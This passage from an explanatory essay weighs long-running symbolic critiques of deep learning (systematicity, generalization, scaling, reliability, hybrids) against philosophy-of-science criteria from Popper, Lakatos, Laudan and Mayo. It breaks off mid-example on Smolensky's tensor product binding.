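# Have the long-running criticisms of deep learning been borne out?

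## The dispute between symbolic and neural approaches, and what the critics predicted

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has been the dominant method in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2012. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that training adjusts. The older symbolic approach holds that thinking consists of manipulating structured symbols by explicit rules, and its programs follow rules that people wrote by hand. Since the 1980s critics of neural networks, many of them philosophers and psychologists sympathetic to the symbolic approach, have argued that networks cannot combine ideas systematically, cannot go far beyond their training examples and will keep making unpredictable errors. The best-known critics are the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who wrote together in 1988,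 and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who has made similar arguments since the 1990s.

### One sentence, two kinds of program

To parse the sentence "John loves Mary", a symbolic program starts with a vocabulary that lists "John" and "Mary" as noun phrases and "loves" as a transitive verb. Under one rule, a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence. Under another, whatever comes before the verb is the lover (the agent), and whatever comes after it is the beloved (the patient). The program applies both rules and stores a structure such as loves(agent: John, patient: Mary). If someone asks who is loved, it looks up the patient and prints "Mary". The same rules cover "Mary loves John" and any other names in the vocabulary. A programmer can read every step, but a misspelt verb may stop the program altogether.

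A neural network has no such slots or written rules. It consists of units, each holding a number, its activation, and of weighted connections between the units. The designer turns the words into numbers on a layer of input units. Each unit in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple function f:

activation = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

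The results pass through one or more "hidden" layers to the output units. If the question is who is loved, there might be one output unit for each name, such as "John" or "Mary", and the most active unit gives the answer. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. During training, researchers give the network many sentences with the right answers. After each one, a procedure called backpropagation adjusts all the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the right answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, this typically takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. Whatever the network has learned about loving is then spread across its weights, so nobody can point to a single place where the rule is stored.

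Researchers test the network on sentences they kept out of training. If it answers those correctly too, it has generalized. How much that shows depends on which sentences they choose. A random sample from the same collection will mostly resemble the training sentences. A harder test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the training examples in some specified way, for example by being longer or by putting a name in a position where it never appeared in training.

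Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, described a very small test of this harder kind that he ran in 1997. He trained three-layer networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns the number it receives, using only even numbers. The units stood for binary digits, so the units for 4, 2 and 1 together represented 7. He then tested the networks on both odd and even numbers. They copied the even numbers from training and some new ones, such as 6 and 14, but failed on all the odd numbers. Given 15, for instance, a network returned 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example had required the last output unit to switch on. Adding hidden units and layers did not help.

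The answer 14 is logically consistent with the examples. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus pointed out that examples like these fit the rule "copy even numbers and subtract one from odd numbers" just as well as the rule "copy everything". People choose the second rule. He objected that the networks did not generalize as people do, which is a problem for a theory of the human mind but may or may not be one for engineering.

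### Systematicity, compositionality and variable binding

Systematicity is the property that a mind able to think one thought can also think its structural variants. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that no native English speaker can say that John loves the girl without knowing how to say that the girl loves John. They contrasted this with learning from a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and still be unable to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. They thought some network models of the time had a similar defect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had proposed representing an individual and a role together as a single item, so that John-as-lover was one item and John-as-beloved another. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that nothing in such a scheme explains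 why a mind that has one of these items should also have the other.

Compositionality is the property that the parts of an expression, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) gave the example of a person who learns the invented verb "to dax" and immediately understands "dax twice". Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that nobody knows exactly how compositional natural languages are.

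Variable binding means assigning a value to a placeholder, so that one rule applies to any value. In "John loves Mary" the placeholder is the agent of loving, and the sentence binds it to John. A rule such as "the agent of loving has a feeling about the patient" then applies to John, Peter or a person whose name nobody has heard before. This mechanism would explain systematicity, which is a pattern in what people can do. Marcus thought networks could bind variables, and in 1998 he described ways of building the mechanism from units, such as activating the unit for John and the unit for the agent of loving in a common rhythm, or setting aside a separate bank of units for each placeholder. The networks that psychologists were using at the time did neither.

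### From symbolic AI to reasoning models

Both approaches trace back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described how neuron-like units could compute logical functions such as AND and OR. By the late 1950s, according to Marcus's *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, the field had split. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built programs that manipulated symbols, while Frank Rosenblatt worked on early neural networks called perceptrons. A mathematical critique in 1969 helped to cool interest in perceptrons for more than a decade. Symbolic AI also disappointed, and Marcus admits that purely symbolic systems did a poor job of recognising images and speech. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s, tried to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. According to a history in Communications of the ACM, it served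 mostly to expose the limits of that method.

Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their collaborators published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed Processing*. They argued that networks of simple units that learn from examples can explain cognition, a view called connectionism. One of their models learned to form the past tenses of English verbs with no rule for adding "-ed". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied two years later that a network without structured representations cannot explain why minds are systematic, and that a network with them merely implements a symbol system.

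Marcus moved the argument from what networks can represent to what they can learn, first in the 1998 article and then in *The Algebraic Mind* (Marcus, 2001). The book also split the symbolic view of the mind into three hypotheses, any of which could be false while the others held. The first was that the mind represents relationships between variables. The second was that it builds structures inside structures, as in "the book that is on the table". The third was that it represents individuals separately from kinds, so that a fact about the cat Felix does not become a fact about cats.

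In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights on about a million labelled photographs and achieved the best results yet on ImageNet, a test of object recognition. Deep learning soon took over speech recognition and translation as well. With this success, the target of the criticism changed. Marcus had disputed psychologists' models of children and adults in the 1990s, but in *Deep Learning* he listed ten concerns about a technology in which companies were investing billions of dollars.

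Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next word in very large amounts of text. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, and its researchers reported "scaling laws", which describe how prediction improves regularly as networks, training data and computing power grow. Hinton told an interviewer that year that deep learning was "going to be able to do everything". Marcus's Nautilus essay of March 2022 was largely a response to that optimism, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later. Since 2024 developers have added reasoning models, which are language models trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to write out intermediate steps before answering.

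### Five claims and what would count against them

The criticisms amount to five claims that have to be judged separately. The critics mostly gave no thresholds for success or failure, so the last column of the table gives tests based on their wording.

| Claim | Critic and date | Original wording | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation: networks that do not implement symbol systems cannot explain why minds are systematic | Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988 | "the architecture of the mind is not a Connectionist network" | A network that implements no symbol system and whose design nevertheless guarantees systematic thought; or evidence that human minds have arbitrary gaps |
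| Generalization: networks fail outside the range or the combinations that training covered | Marcus, 1998 | "cannot learn to extend universals outside the training space" | Ordinary networks that learn a rule from limited examples and apply it to inputs with features absent from training |
| Scaling: more data and computing power alone will not remove these failures or produce general intelligence | Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning" | Continued gains in reasoning and truthfulness from greater scale, with no change of method |
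| Reliability: networks will go on making confident and unpredictable errors | Marcus, 2018 | "its answers often cannot be fully trusted" | Error rates on unusual inputs as low as those of competent people, and errors that users can anticipate |
| Hybrid: success will require explicit symbolic machinery joined to networks | Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | "hybrid AI, not deep learning alone (nor symbols alone)" | Networks without symbolic components that match the best hybrids at arithmetic, planning and long chains of reasoning |

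The explanation claim is the hardest of the five to test by looking at what a machine can do. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that somebody might build a network that happened to be systematic, but they wrote that a connectionist must also specify a mechanism that makes every mind systematic. They said it would count against their own view if people had odd gaps in their reasoning, such as being able to draw a conclusion from a premise with two or four parts but not from one with three. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder noted that several researchers had offered network models in reply to the challenge, and that it was generally unclear whether the models met it. Readers can disagree about whether a network that binds variables refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn or merely implements a symbol system in units.

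The generalization claim is much more definite. Marcus conceded that the networks in question could represent the relevant rules, and made his claim about learning. He applied it specifically to feedforward networks, in which activation travels only from input to output, and simple recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back as a short-term memory. Lake and Baroni later tested more modern recurrent networks on invented commands. The networks did well when test commands closely resembled training commands, but "fail spectacularly", in the words of the paper's abstract, when the test required systematic recombination. This result describes particular networks in 2017, and becomes a prediction only if someone adds that later networks will fail in the same way. Marcus came close to adding this in 2018, when he wrote that the problem had persisted for nearly two decades and was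 a reason to look for different kinds of solutions.

Marcus gave two main reasons for the scaling claim. First, models had improved steadily at predicting words, which he did not accept as a measure of comprehension. Second, the scaling laws were observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also cited results from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He worded the claim cautiously ("may already", "perhaps"), though the essay's title is not cautious. Reasoning models make the claim hard to judge because their developers changed the training method as well as the amount of computing power.

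Marcus had experimental evidence for the reliability claim from the start. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages. When they inserted an irrelevant sentence into each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. Vision systems had misclassified a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. In 2022 Marcus added an example from GPT-3. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis described a thirsty person who has poured a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and the model continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

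Marcus has since said that he warned of hallucinations, the confident false statements of language models, as early as 2001. The outline in the opening chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* supports a narrower claim. In it, Marcus said he would argue in chapter 5 that the usual networks cannot distinguish an individual from its kind. A system with that weakness might well transfer facts from one person to similar people, and some hallucinations look like this. But the outline is about models of the human mind and does not predict how machines that write text would behave. The general claim about reliability is more safely dated to 2018.

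Marcus was making the hybrid claim before the version in the table. In 2018 he argued for joining deep learning to symbolic systems, as one of four possible ways forward. Whether the claim has held up depends largely on what counts as a hybrid. Marcus included AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because it combines neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves. By that standard, hybrids were already among the best-known successes of the deep learning era, and a language model that runs a calculator or a proof checker would presumably qualify too. Someone who expected the symbolic part to handle most of the reasoning would use a stricter definition.

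### Minds, machines and the scope of "cannot"

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about psychology. They had "no objection at all" to networks as an account of how a brain might physically carry out symbolic processes, and they made no forecast about commercial software. Marcus likewise asked in his 1998 article whether networks make the inferences that people make. In his later writing, he asks whether deep learning can lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with human flexibility across unfamiliar problems. Evidence about one of these questions may not answer the other. If a language model handled new combinations of words perfectly after training on far more text than any child hears, that would count heavily against the engineering criticism but leave open whether children learn in the same way.

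Saying that networks of one kind cannot do something is also very different from saying that no network can. Marcus, at least, did not make the broader claim, though the critics are often remembered as having made it. In the preface to *The Algebraic Mind* he complained that audiences took him for an "anti-connectionist" whatever he told them, and in the first chapter he says that he does "not argue that no form of connectionism can succeed". Nine of the ten headings for his concerns in 2018 contain the words "thus far". He was still describing neural networks "as they are usually used" when he spoke to Leah Hoffmann of Communications of the ACM after his book *Taming Silicon Valley* was published.

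These qualifications were there from the beginning, so it would be unfair to treat them as a retreat. But they let a critic who objects only to networks without symbolic machinery describe any successful network as having acquired some. Marcus moved slightly in this direction in 2022, when he remarked that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model, look remarkably like symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry suggests that whether a brain contains symbolic processing may be a matter of degree, and the same could be true of artificial networks. In that case, some of the dispute would be about where to draw the line between symbolic and non-symbolic processing.

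### Critics with different remedies

People who agreed that deep learning had serious limits disagreed about how to address them. Marcus opened his 2018 paper with a remark by François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, that vision and speech had "entered diminishing returns territory", and he credited Chollet with similar points about generalization beyond the training examples. Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which a neural network guides the search for a short program that reproduces the given examples. This is a kind of hybrid, but the system writes its own rules instead of relying on knowledge that people have encoded by hand. Marcus puts more weight on such knowledge, since so much of what people know already exists in symbolic form.

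Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, also thought that networks depended too much on human labels. He proposed unsupervised learning, for example training a network to predict the next frame of a video, so that the right answers come from the data. Marcus replied that this was useful but did not by itself solve the problems on his list. In 2015 LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had ended a survey in *Nature* with what Marcus reads as a call to replace symbol manipulation outright. LeCun could therefore accept much of Marcus's criticism of existing networks while rejecting the hybrid claim, and the failures of those networks would not show which of the two was right about the remedy. Large language models learn in the way LeCun recommended, by prediction without human labels. LeCun has since argued that predicting text is not enough, and that machines will need to learn how the physical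 world behaves.

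## Criteria for judging a research programme

In 1997 Marcus's small networks failed to copy odd numbers after training on even ones. The result showed only that those networks did not learn the rule from those examples. Critics have drawn much wider conclusions from such failures, and optimists have done the same with later successes. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much a single result can show, and their proposals offer a way to check both sides' conclusions.

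### What a failed test refutes

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong. Good theories take risks, and scientists should drop a theory once it fails a test. If T is a theory and O is something it predicts, the reasoning is simple:

If T, then O.
Not O.
Therefore, not T.

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out a difficulty in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later made it famous. A theory hardly ever predicts anything by itself. Newton's laws do not tell an astronomer where Mars will be tonight unless the astronomer adds assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. With these auxiliary assumptions written out as A₁ to Aₙ, the argument becomes:

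Suppose a theory and a set of auxiliary assumptions together imply a prediction. If the prediction fails, then the theory or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from the failed prediction alone.

At least one item in the list is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. In Marcus's experiment, T might be the claim that ordinary networks can learn general rules from examples. The auxiliary assumptions would include the claims that the networks had enough hidden units, that binary digits were a sensible way to present numbers, and that even numbers alone were enough to pick out the rule. Marcus checked the first assumption by adding units and layers, but a defender of networks could still blame the binary digits or the examples.

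Critics can defend their claims against contrary evidence in similar ways. Suppose a critic claims that networks cannot apply a rule outside their training space, and a network then does so. The critic can reply that the test items were not outside that space, or that the network had acquired symbolic machinery in its weights.

It is also hard to assign credit for a success. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that the successes of deep learning belong to many-layered networks trained with backpropagation, typically in specific forms such as the transformer, the design behind large language models, rather than to neural networks generally. How far ChatGPT vindicates the connectionists of 1986 therefore depends on how much of its success comes from their idea of simple units that learn, rather than from later designs, data and computing power.

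### Lakatos on research programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failed prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), one of his main examples was the orbit of Mercury, which shifts in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers knew this for decades and kept the theory until Einstein offered a better one. Similarly, Copernicus's theory predicted that nearby stars would appear to shift against distant ones as the Earth moved, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three hundred years after he published.

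Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of central assumptions. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, researchers change the belt and leave the core alone. Lakatos called their rough plan for making such changes the positive heuristic. For example, when a planet's orbit differed from what they had predicted, Newton's followers could look for an unseen planet instead of abandoning his laws.

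Without a further condition, this would excuse any amount of stubbornness. Lakatos required each new theory to predict something its predecessor did not, and at least some of these new predictions to come true. He called a programme progressive if it met both requirements and degenerating if it did not. Newton's programme was progressive when Edmond Halley used it to predict that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in about 1758, which it did. Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized society. Marxists explained the failure of this prediction only after the revolution happened in Russia.

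Lakatos at first counted a prediction as novel only if nobody already knew the fact. His colleague Elie Zahar loosened this criterion, and Lakatos agreed. A known fact also counts if no rival programme predicts it and nobody designed the programme's core to explain it, which is why Einstein's explanation of the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit qualifies. The change is useful for AI, where the test often exists before the system. A language model's good result on an old examination can count as a novel success, provided its developers did not build or train it for that examination.

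Lakatos never said how long a programme may go without success. Paul Feyerabend, his main opponent, asked why researchers should not always wait a little longer. He also argued that if researchers must abandon any programme judged to be degenerating, they will abandon some that would have recovered, and if they need not do anything, the judgement hardly differs from "anything goes". Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, though he expected people in a degenerating programme to admit its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dilemma as unsolved.

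Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes "stagnant" as a third, neutral category for programmes that cannot make progress because the experiments are out of reach, as in parts of fundamental physics. Deep learning does not fit this category, because researchers can run plenty of experiments on networks. But Branahl also quotes Lakatos using "stagnating" to criticise a programme that only explains chance discoveries, or a rival's discoveries, after the event. Engineers who find by trial that a larger model can do arithmetic, and then work out why, are open to this criticism, as are symbolic theorists who explain a language model's success only after seeing it.

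Larry Laudan suggested a more practical standard in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He asked how many important problems a research tradition has solved, and how many difficulties it has left or created, including contradictions within its own theories. An unsolved problem counts against a tradition mainly when a rival has solved it. Laudan did not insist on novel predictions, and he allowed a tradition's core to change over time. He also distinguished accepting a tradition from pursuing it, so a researcher could reasonably pursue one that was improving quickly without believing it was the best so far.

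Laudan's standard suits engineering better than Lakatos's does, because working speech recognition counts as a solved problem whether or not anyone predicted it. The difficulty is deciding how much weight to give each problem. Someone who cares most about the range of tasks a system can do will rate deep learning much higher than someone who cares most about avoiding strange errors.

### The cores and belts of the two programmes

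Millière (2024) argues in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* that modern networks have in practice overcome many of the limits that critics attributed to connectionism, thanks to greater depth, more data, more computing power and more specialized designs. In Lakatos's terms, these are all changes to the protective belt. The table gives one plausible reconstruction of both programmes as accounts of intelligence in people and machines, though few of the people involved have stated their core assumptions in this form.

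| | Symbolic programme | Neural programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Thinking consists of operations on structured symbols, and a system without them cannot think as people do | Thinking arises from many simple units, and learning sets the connections between them |
| Protective belt | Which rules and structures there are; whether they come from evolution, learning or a programmer; how neurons carry them out | How many layers there are; how the units connect; what data and training signals the network receives |
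| Usual response to failure | Add rules or knowledge, or leave perception to a network | Change the design, the data or the training, or build a larger network |
| Example of a novel success | A system with explicit variables applies a new rule to unfamiliar cases, as its designers said it would, while networks of every size fail | A network without symbolic components gains an ability at a size or with a training method that researchers named in advance |

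Of the critics' five claims, the explanation claim is closest to the core of the symbolic programme. The generalization, scaling and reliability claims are predictions about deep learning, and LeCun's criticisms show that people with no sympathy for the symbolic programme can make them. The hybrid claim combines ideas from both programmes' cores, so if hybrids turned out best, neither programme would deserve all the credit.

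### Revising a claim and moving the goalposts

Lakatos allowed both sides to revise their belts. What he objected to was a revision that accommodates the latest result and predicts nothing else.

The most tempting revision for critics is to say, with Fodor and Pylyshyn, that each successful network merely implements a symbol system. A critic who always says this can never be proved wrong. The revision becomes legitimate if the critic predicts what researchers will find inside a successful network, for example that it stores a role such as "the lover" separately from whoever fills it. Millière reports that researchers have found something like variable binding in trained networks, but with roles and fillers only partly separate. He thinks defenders of a symbolic language of thought have to commit to details about how representations combine, or their hypothesis becomes trivial.

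The optimists' equivalent is "a bigger model will fix it." If they don't specify a size or a date, they can blame every failure on insufficient scale. OpenAI's scaling laws were better because they let researchers calculate in advance how well a larger model would predict text. That counts as a novel prediction by Lakatos's standard, but the laws did not specify which abilities would appear as models grew.

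Changing a test can also be legitimate. If a model passes by exploiting a clue that the designers overlooked, the auxiliary assumption that passing required the ability in question was false. The designers can repair the test, as long as they say beforehand what result they expect and accept the result they get. People who accuse AI critics of moving the goalposts often mean that the critics did not do this.

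### Severe tests

Results can agree with a claim simply because the test was too easy. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has built a theory of evidence around this problem. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on her blog Error Statistics, she states as a minimum requirement that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding the claim's flaws. Proper support requires a severe test, which the claim would probably have failed if it were false.

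Mayo illustrates this with an experiment on vision. Researchers show people and networks labelled examples of objects whose category depends on how their parts are arranged. Both do well on new objects with the familiar arrangement. This result agrees with the claim that networks recognize objects as people do, but it would also occur if the networks used only the parts and ignored their arrangement. So the researchers swap the upper and lower parts. People now assign the object to a different category, but the networks do not.

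The requirement applies equally to evidence of failure. A failed test supports "networks cannot do this" only if a network that could do it would probably have passed. If a question is ambiguous or leaves too little room for the answer, even a capable network will fail. Marcus's 1997 test was a fairly severe test of the claim that ordinary three-layer networks would copy unseen digits, but it had almost no chance of revealing what a network of a quite different design might do.

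### Weighing a failure and a later success

On the likelihood view of evidence, a result favours one hypothesis over another if the result is more probable under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the result favours it.

Take two hypotheses about a task that a network has just failed. The absolute one is "no network can do this", and the narrow one is "this network with this data cannot". The figures that follow are invented. Suppose that failure had a probability of 0.95 under the absolute hypothesis and 0.90 under the narrow one:

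0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

The failure barely separates them. Years later, a different network with different data succeeds. Under the absolute hypothesis this should almost never happen, so give it a probability of 0.02, which allows for a faulty test. The narrow hypothesis leaves the matter open, so give it 0.50:

0.50 / 0.02 = 25

The success favours the narrow hypothesis by 25 to 1. Someone who began 80% confident in the absolute hypothesis, with the narrow one as the only alternative, would be about 81% confident after the failure and 14% after the success. About 60 independent failures would balance that one success. In practice it would take many more, because networks of the same period share designs and training methods, so their failures are not independent.

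The success is much weaker evidence about why the later network did better. An optimist who believed that greater scale would be enough might have given success a probability of 0.90. That is only 1.8 times the probability under the narrow hypothesis, so the result weakly supports the view that scale was responsible.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the quality of the test. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answers leaked into the training data, and that a leak guarantees success. The probability of success is then about 0.61 under the absolute hypothesis and 0.80 under the narrow one, and their ratio falls from 25 to about 1.3.

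Anyone can also write a hypothesis after seeing the result and give that result a probability of 1, so the calculation is fair only when applied to claims people made beforehand, as they worded them. Marcus did not make the absolute claim, so the hypothetical success would not count 25 to 1 against him. It would count heavily against anyone who had cited him as showing that networks could never do the task.

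### An appraisal of neural networks as models of the brain

In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), the neuroscientists Doerig, Sommers and colleagues applied Lakatos's criteria to one branch of the neural programme, the use of artificial neural networks as models of the brain. They defined the core as the assumption that such models are the best way to understand the brain's computations, representations and learning. The belt contains specific hypotheses, such as the claim that a certain type of network is a good model of human vision. Doerig and colleagues judged the programme "highly progressive".

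Doerig and colleagues take their main evidence from the history of vision models. In the early 2010s, researchers found that activity in networks trained on labelled photographs resembled activity along the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Critics objected that people do not need millions of labelled examples, and that brains have feedback connections, which these networks lacked. Networks later trained without labels matched the brain about as well or better, and networks with feedback connections better matched the later part of the brain's response to an image. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the objections were "signposts, not roadblocks".

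Neural networks have also produced good examples of the novel predictions Lakatos asked for. Researchers used networks to design artificial images that should strongly excite particular neurons in animals, and the neurons fired more than they did for any natural image. Another group derived a map of object features from a network trained to classify objects. The map matched the responses of neurons in the macaque visual cortex, including a region whose preferences nobody had been able to identify.

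The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-workers think that most of the evidence in this field is much weaker. *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) argued that severe tests matter especially for networks, which have so many adjustable weights that they can solve one task in many different ways. *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, also by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, replied that the Lakatosian defence rebuts a claim nobody had made, that the failure of one model refutes all networks. It objected that researchers usually check how well a network predicts brain activity or behaviour for a collection of images, without changing anything to find out why the network predicts them. A network that relies on texture can predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape, because texture and shape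 are correlated in ordinary photographs.

Bowers and colleagues cite a well-known study which reported that language models predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. The study's appendices showed that in three of its four datasets the explainable part was only 4% to 10% of the total variation, and that the models also predicted activity in brain areas that do not specialize in language. Bowers and colleagues admit some successes in controlled experiments, such as a network that learned without labels and made the same errors as people in judging glossiness, but they consider these exceptions.

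Bowers gave a newer example in a comment on Error Statistics. Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, did better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. When Bowers and his colleagues changed the materials, it could often recall 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven. He says *Nature*, which had published the model, rejected their critique partly because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it was not a theory. Another journal objected that a different model might pass, which may well be true but does not support the claim that Centaur behaves like a person.

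The criticism weakens claims that existing networks work like brains much more than it weakens the work on images that excited neurons, because there the experimenters changed the input and observed the effect. Nor does it refute the programme as a whole, and Bowers and colleagues say explicitly that they do not want researchers to abandon it. Still, the verdict of "highly progressive" means less than it seems to, because the programme's core is very broad. Doerig and colleagues answer the symbolic objection by saying that networks can in principle implement symbol systems, and they treat this as a direction for research within their own programme, though Fodor and Pylyshyn would have counted a network that did so as a success for theirs.

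### The perceptron controversy

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical critique of neural networks, helped to cool interest in them. Its theorems were correct, but many people drew a conclusion from them that did not follow.

A perceptron adds up weighted inputs and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Training adjusts only this one layer of weights. Consider "exclusive or", which should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy four conditions:

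- both inputs off, output off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on, output on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on, output on: w₂ > θ
- both on, output off: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all the conditions. Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that first pass an image through fixed detectors. For example, such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd or even only if at least one detector takes input from the entire image.

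A network with one extra layer can compute "exclusive or". One hidden unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit switches on when only the first hidden unit is active. In 1969 researchers lacked a good general method for training hidden units. Minsky and Papert suspected that networks with more layers would be "sterile" too, but they called this an intuitive judgment and invited others to test it. In Lakatos's terms, their theorems refuted a hypothesis in the protective belt, that one trainable layer is enough. In 1986, training several layers with backpropagation became the standard replacement.

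The wider conclusion, that neural networks had no future, spread anyway. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this official reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with its own authorities and control over resources. Researchers closer to the subject interpreted the proofs in various ways, and the official history changed after networks revived in the late 1980s. Papert retold the affair as Snow White in *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website The Daily Papert. In his version, one of two sister sciences wants the Defense Department's research money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen she sends to kill the other.

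Olazaran's study explains why people accepted the verdict so readily. Better funding would not necessarily have produced deep learning in the 1970s, when computers were far slower and large datasets did not exist. A sceptic in 1975 could fairly have said that the neural programme was making little progress, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of progress as permanent.

Lakatos's circle made a similar mistake. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that environmental explanations of group differences in IQ scores were a degenerating programme compared with hereditary ones. In 1987 James Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain.

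### Rules for critics and optimists

The same rules should apply to both sides:

1. Judge a claim in the words its author published at the time, including the qualifications. If the author later weakens it, judge the new version separately.
2. Count a failure against the systems that researchers tested. Extend it to a wider class only if it persisted when they changed the design, the data and the computing power.
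3. Count a success only if the test would probably have exposed a shortcut or leaked answers. Count a failure only if a system with the ability would probably have passed.
4. Credit a revised theory once it has predicted something new and the prediction has come true. Until then, treat the original version as refuted and the revised one as untested.
5. Do not treat one programme's failure as the other's success. When a hybrid does well, look for experiments that remove one component at a time before deciding which of them did the work.
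6. Keep claims about human minds apart from claims about machines, because a system can be useful without working as people do.
7. Put a date on every verdict, and leave the question open if the evidence is about as probable on one answer as on the other.

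## Arguments from theory about what neural networks can represent and learn

Unlike a single experiment, a proof or a philosophical argument can cover a whole class of networks at once, but its conclusion applies only where its assumptions hold. Minsky and Papert's theorems covered perceptrons in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn based their argument on what connectionism guarantees as a theory of the mind, and Marcus based his on the equations of backpropagation. More recently, computer scientists have proved limits on transformers.

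### The systematicity argument, premise by premise

An older argument for mental symbols began from the claim that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences. Connectionists could reply that nobody has ever understood more than a finite number. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted a premise that was harder to deny, and chose systematicity:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
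2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it always holds.
3. Thoughts with parts would explain it. If a mind builds the first thought from separate representations of John, loving and the girl, it already has everything it needs to build the second.
4. Connectionism does not require thoughts to have parts. One unit may stand for the first thought and another for the second, and nothing in the theory says that a mind with one unit must have the other.
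5. So the mind, at the level of thoughts, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the first premise to animals. They were willing to bet that any animal that can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle can also learn to choose a picture of a triangle larger than a square.

*Systematicity redux* spells out the dilemma this argument poses for connectionists. If networks cannot explain systematicity, connectionism is an inadequate theory of the mind. If they explain it by implementing a symbol system, connectionism is not an alternative to the symbolic theory.

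Critics have attacked several of the premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to the fourth because connectionists had already made many attempts to give their representations structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Kent Johnson objected to the first, arguing that every careful definition of systematicity makes the premise either trivial or false. David Chalmers thought the argument proved too much, because if no network could be systematic, then neither could the brain or a network that implements a symbol system.

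Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that being a network does not explain why something is systematic. They compared the mind to a VAX, a computer of the time, whose circuits pass electrical activity around a network. Explaining why a VAX prints a particular answer still requires looking at the symbols in its program. Chalmers's objection works against a different claim, that networks cannot be systematic, which many readers have taken from Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper.

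### Smolensky's tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave the best-known reply in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). He showed how a network can bind a role, such as agent, to a filler, such as John, without a dedicated unit for either. Each role and filler is a list of numbers. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role and stores each product in its own unit. It then adds up the results for all the bindings in a sentence.

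Here is a small example with invented numbers:

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1)
agent = (1, 1), patient = (1, −1)

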